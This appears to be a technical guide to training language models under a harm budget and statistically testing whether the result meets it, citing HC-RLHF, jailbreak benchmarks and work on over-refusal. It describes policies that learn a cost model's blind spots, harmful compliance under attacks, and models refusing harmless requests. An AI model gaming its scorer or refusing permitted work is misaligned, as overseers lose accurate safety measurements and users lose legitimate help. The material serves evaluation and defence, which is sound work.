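1. Define the population of harmful prompts to which the budget applies. For each update, draw 64 of them at random and generate one response to each. Use these responses only to update λ. At a 10% violation rate, averaging over four batches gives a standard error of about 1.9 points.
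2. Sample the other harmful prompts at least eight times each with the current policy. Put 16 prompts with mixed outcomes into the batch. Set aside the prompts that always lead to harm and train on them with supervised safe responses until the policy sometimes answers them safely.
3. Add 24 benign prompts that match the harmful ones in subject and wording. Check by hand that they really are harmless, and give refusals of them their own cost and budget.
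4. Fill the remaining 24 places with ordinary tasks that represent what the policy will do in use. Keep the numbers in steps 2 to 4 fixed for every batch instead of relying on random mixing.
5. Average the harm cost over harmful prompts only and the refusal cost over benign prompts only. If the measurement responses are missing from an update, leave the harm multiplier unchanged.
6. Record how many groups of each type have contrast. When fewer than a quarter of the harmful groups do, search for new mixed prompts or increase the number of harmful prompts.
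7. If task performance falls, measure the inner product of the safety and task gradients over several batches. When it is consistently negative, try adding task examples first. If that isn't enough, project the gradients in a way that protects the safety limit.

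## Testing whether the trained policy meets the limit

If the cost is under budget when training ends, the operator knows only that one scorer's average on the training prompts was low enough over the last few batches. The finished policy should also be tested on *held-out* prompts, which are prompts not used for training, calibration or choosing a checkpoint. The labels for its responses should come from a source other than the training scorer.

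Harmful responses can be much more common on test prompts than on training prompts. In one of Han's calibrated runs, a judge found harmful help in 3.2% of responses to training prompts over the last 20 updates. Calibrated policies averaged at least 4.8% on new adversarial prompts and at least 12.8% on the HADES attacks, the latter exceeding the 10% budget.

### What to measure

Han's safest policies gave harmful help on 10.1% of the image attacks from the JailbreakV benchmark, about twice their overall rate on new prompts. An operator who needs the limit to hold for every type of attack has to test enough prompts of each type.

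A violation rate of 1% can mean that every prompt fails occasionally or that one prompt in a hundred always fails. The second case is more useful to an attacker, who can reuse the prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four language models on 876 harmful prompts, with 20 combinations of random seed and sampling temperature (a setting that controls how much responses vary). Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts got different verdicts across runs. One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, fully complied with 5.9% of requests overall but with 46% of those for copyrighted text.

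Testing should use the temperature planned for deployment and run the worst-looking prompts several times. Han's main results use the single most likely response to each prompt. When Han sampled three responses per prompt, at least one was harmful for 10.3% of prompts, even with calibration.

A test for over-refusal needs many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because four refusals in 100 requests are compatible with a true rate of almost 9%. For agents and robots, success and safety should be counted together, because separate averages don't show how many successful episodes broke a safety rule. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, reports that number.

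With a 10% budget and the Jev scorer, Han's three training seeds produced policies with harm rates of 7.6%, 5.1% and 9.8%. The average, 7.5%, is within the budget, but the third policy's 95% upper bound is above 11%. The operator deploys one policy, so that policy has to meet the limit. The other seeds show how reliably the training method produces a safe policy.

### How many tests a limit needs

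If a policy's true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean tests, the bound is 0.99%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the minimum number of clean tests needed for several limits. The last column shows how many tests are needed if one of them finds a violation.

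| Limit | Tests needed, no violations | Tests needed, one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

Looser limits leave room for more violations. For a 10% budget, 300 tests with up to 21 violations are enough.

The shortest test often rejects good policies. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.5% meets a 1% limit but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 tests without a violation. With 2,000 tests, the operator can allow 12 violations, and the same policy passes 79% of the time. The operator should fix the number of tests and the pass mark in advance, because extending a test until the policy passes invalidates the bound.

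The usual interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is useless when testing finds no violations, because the standard error is then zero and the interval has no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests because the exact interval used above tends to be too wide. For a safety limit, the wider exact interval is still worth using, because a one-sided 95% Wilson bound would accept a 1% limit after 268 tests without a violation, and a policy with a true rate of exactly 1% has a 6.8% chance of producing that result.

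### Why repeated samples count for less

Ten responses to each of 30 prompts also make 300 tests, but they don't show that the policy meets a 1% limit, because responses to the same prompt tend to be alike. If responses to the same prompt always have the same outcome, finding no violations gives an upper bound of 9.5%, the same as for 30 tests. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 responses count as about 55 independent ones, by the formula used earlier for the cost estimate. Kaur treats this conversion as an approximation and recommends modeling the correlation statistically to calculate the final bound.

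Counting prompts is simpler than counting responses. A prompt fails if any of its responses is harmful. The share of prompts that fail can't be lower than the share of responses that are harmful, so an upper bound on the share of failing prompts is also an upper bound on the share of harmful responses.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates the variation between questions from the random variation between answers to the same question. Sampling more answers per question reduces only the random variation. In Miller's example, where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, even unlimited resampling removes only two-thirds of the variance.

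Related prompts cause the same problem. Miller found that on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled after accounting for the shared passages. If a safety test is built from a few jailbreak templates, ignoring the shared templates can understate the standard error just as much.

Published results often leave out what a reader needs to calculate a bound. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected zero or near-zero results from AI developers. The OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic's result counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. Neither number can be used as a count of independent tests.

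### High-Confidence RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues built a safety test into the training procedure itself. Their method, High-Confidence RLHF (HC-RLHF), appeared in June 2025 and extends Safe RLHF. It works as follows:

1. The software divides the prompts into a training part and a safety part.
2. Training maximises reward under a deliberately strict constraint, m + Ks ≤ τ. Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the cost, τ is the limit, and K sets the safety margin.
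3. The finished policy answers the n prompts in the safety part, and the cost model scores the answers. The upper bound on the mean cost is m + ts/√n, where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the allowed failure probability δ.
4. If the bound is at or below τ, the procedure returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the operator can keep the previous model.

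Suppose the costs have a standard deviation of 10, the limit is 0 and δ is 0.1. With 4,000 safety prompts, t is 1.28, so the policy passes if its mean cost is below about −0.2. With 128 responses per update, the training constraint requires a mean cost of about −5. The larger margin allows for noisy batches and for the many versions of the policy that training tries on the same data.

The procedure has at most a probability δ of returning an unsafe policy, meaning one whose mean cost exceeds the limit. Suppose δ = 0.1 and training always produces unsafe candidates. Up to 10% of runs could still return a policy, and every returned policy would be unsafe, so the guarantee doesn't mean that a returned policy has a 90% chance of being safe. Retrying after a failed test also weakens the guarantee. If five unsafe candidates each have a 10% chance of passing a fresh test, there is a 41% chance that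 at least one passes. Testing each at δ = 0.02 keeps that chance below 10%.

#### Results

Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with resampled datasets of 1,000 prompts and δ = 0.1. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. With no failures in 30 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, just under the guaranteed maximum of 10%. But the trials reused the same underlying data, so they were not fully independent. Because no candidate was unsafe, the experiment also could not show whether the test rejects unsafe policies.

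A second experiment used Llama 3.2-3B, with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 safety prompts. HC-RLHF met limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12 on held-out data, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. This was a single trial, and Safe RLHF might have met those two limits if it had trained with a similar margin.

On 100 unseen prompts, GPT-4o mini judged the HC-RLHF version of Llama more harmless than the Safe RLHF version 46% of the time and less harmless 29% of the time. It judged the HC-RLHF version more helpful 55% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time. The sample is too small to rule out that the difference in harmlessness is due to chance.

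#### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the average score from a cost model, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. It also doesn't account for the cost model's errors. The limit of 0 is a particular problem because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on rankings, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses to set the zero point.

The proof assumes that the average cost follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for 4,000 graded scores but not for rare violations. Chittepu and colleagues suggest Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative, which only requires costs to lie within a known range but is very cautious. For an indicator cost, 4,000 tests without a violation and δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's upper bound on the violation rate is 1.7%, while the exact binomial bound is 0.06%. A test based on human labels and the exact bound would therefore fit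 most violation limits better.

The guarantee also does not cover a change in the prompts, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. Kaur shows that a clean test result on one mixture of prompts does not bound the harm rate on another unless the two have a known relationship. If users start sending a kind of request that the test left out, the policy could fail on all of those requests.

Testing against adversaries is harder still, because they choose each prompt after seeing the previous answer. Kaur counts a whole attack campaign as one test, however many prompts it uses. A failed campaign is informative only if the same attackers usually succeed against unsafe models and usually fail against acceptable ones. If they would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If they would break 90% of unsafe models but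 also 85% of acceptable ones, it divides the odds by only 1.5. Estimating these rates requires running the attack on models whose safety is already known.

### Detecting a policy that pleases the scorer

Chittepu and colleagues warn that a policy's learned reward can keep rising while its real quality falls. Similarly, the harm measured by a cost model can keep falling while real harm rises. To detect this, the operator can save several checkpoints and have both the cost model used in training and an independent judge label their answers to the same held-out prompts. If the harm rate falls from 12% to 4% according to the cost model but only from 12% to 11% according to the judge, most of the apparent improvement comes from harm that the cost model fails to detect.

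The judge should come from a different model family and should never supply the training reward. Its judgments should also be checked against human judgments on the trained policy's responses. Agreement measured on the starting model's responses can overstate agreement on the trained policy's, because training favours responses that the scorer misjudges.

Simple percentages overstate agreement when harm is rare. Suppose two judges each flag 5% of responses as harmful but never flag the same one. They still agree on 90% of responses. *Cohen's κ* corrects for chance agreement. It is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. In this example κ is −0.05. Larsen's two judges agreed on 89% of responses, with a κ of 0.62.

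Han's human annotator labeled responses without seeing the judges' verdicts and agreed with the main judge at κ = 0.85. Even so, the judge estimated the harm rate across all the models at 9.9%, compared with 11.2% from the human labels. The judge flagged 72% of the harmful responses, and 81% of the responses it flagged were harmful. These figures explain the difference, since 9.9% × 0.81 / 0.72 is about 11%. With a 10% limit, this correction would change the result from a pass to a failure.

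Human labelling has to include responses that the judge labelled safe, because any harm it missed is in those responses. If people check 300 of them chosen at random and find nothing harmful, the share of harmful responses among all those labelled safe is probably below 1%.

### Measuring both kinds of error

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open-weight models on four benchmarks. The table shows results for four of the models on OR-Bench, which contains both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound risky.

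| Model | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across the 21 models, the correlation between the two errors was −0.03, so a high refusal rate is no evidence that a model is safe. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. The comparison also doesn't show that training can reduce one error without affecting the other, because the models had different developers and training data. Changing the penalty or the benign examples for a single model often reduces one error but increases the other.

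Measured over-refusal also depends on the test. Airavata refused 41% of harmless requests on OR-Bench but only 1.6% on XSTest. Averages can hide differences between prompts about different demographic groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall on the ToxiGen benchmark, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people.

Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges. Across the models they tested, the judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.99, but their harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.36. One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful-compliance rate on ToxiGen at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%, so whether the model met a 1% limit could depend on the judge.

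The human check doesn't show which judge was right. Al Hasan and Biswas report that a person reviewed 50 cases on which the judges disagreed, and agreed with one judge in 47 and the other in 41. A single label can't match two different verdicts, so those counts could total at most 50. The judges must have agreed on most of the 50 cases.

### What to change after a failed test

If a policy fails, the pattern of failures suggests which earlier choice to revisit. The retrained policy needs new test prompts, because the old ones have influenced its training.

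| Failed test | Likely cause | What to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer's average is over budget even on training prompts | The multiplier has hit its cap, cancelled out or not had time to rise | The order of normalisation, the multiplier's step size and cap, and the length of training |
| The scorer reports a pass, but human labels show too much harm | The scorer's average is wrong, or the policy has learned its blind spots | Calibration with new labels, or a different scorer |
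| The mean cost passes, but too many responses are harmful | Very safe responses offset harmful ones | An indicator or rectified cost |
| The violation rate passes, but a few sessions do great damage | The cost ignores severity | A graded cost with a lower budget or a tail limit |
| Training prompts pass, but one type of attack fails | The training prompts don't cover that attack | The prompt mixture, with a separate budget for that type |
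| A few prompts fail almost every time | Their groups contain no safe response to reinforce | Supervised safe examples |
| The agent avoids the final harmful step but still makes the earlier mistake | The cost arrives too late to identify the mistake | A cost critic, outcome labels for each step or an earlier cost |
| The policy refuses too many harmless requests | The penalty is too strong, or the benign prompts are too easy to recognise | Matched benign prompts and a refusal budget |
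| Task performance falls | Safety updates outweigh or oppose task updates | The share of task prompts, the penalty weight and gradient projection |
| Some training seeds pass and others fail | Training is unstable or too short | The multiplier's starting value and step size, and a lower training budget |
| There are no violations, but the upper bound is over the limit | The test is too small | The number of independent test prompts, before any retraining |
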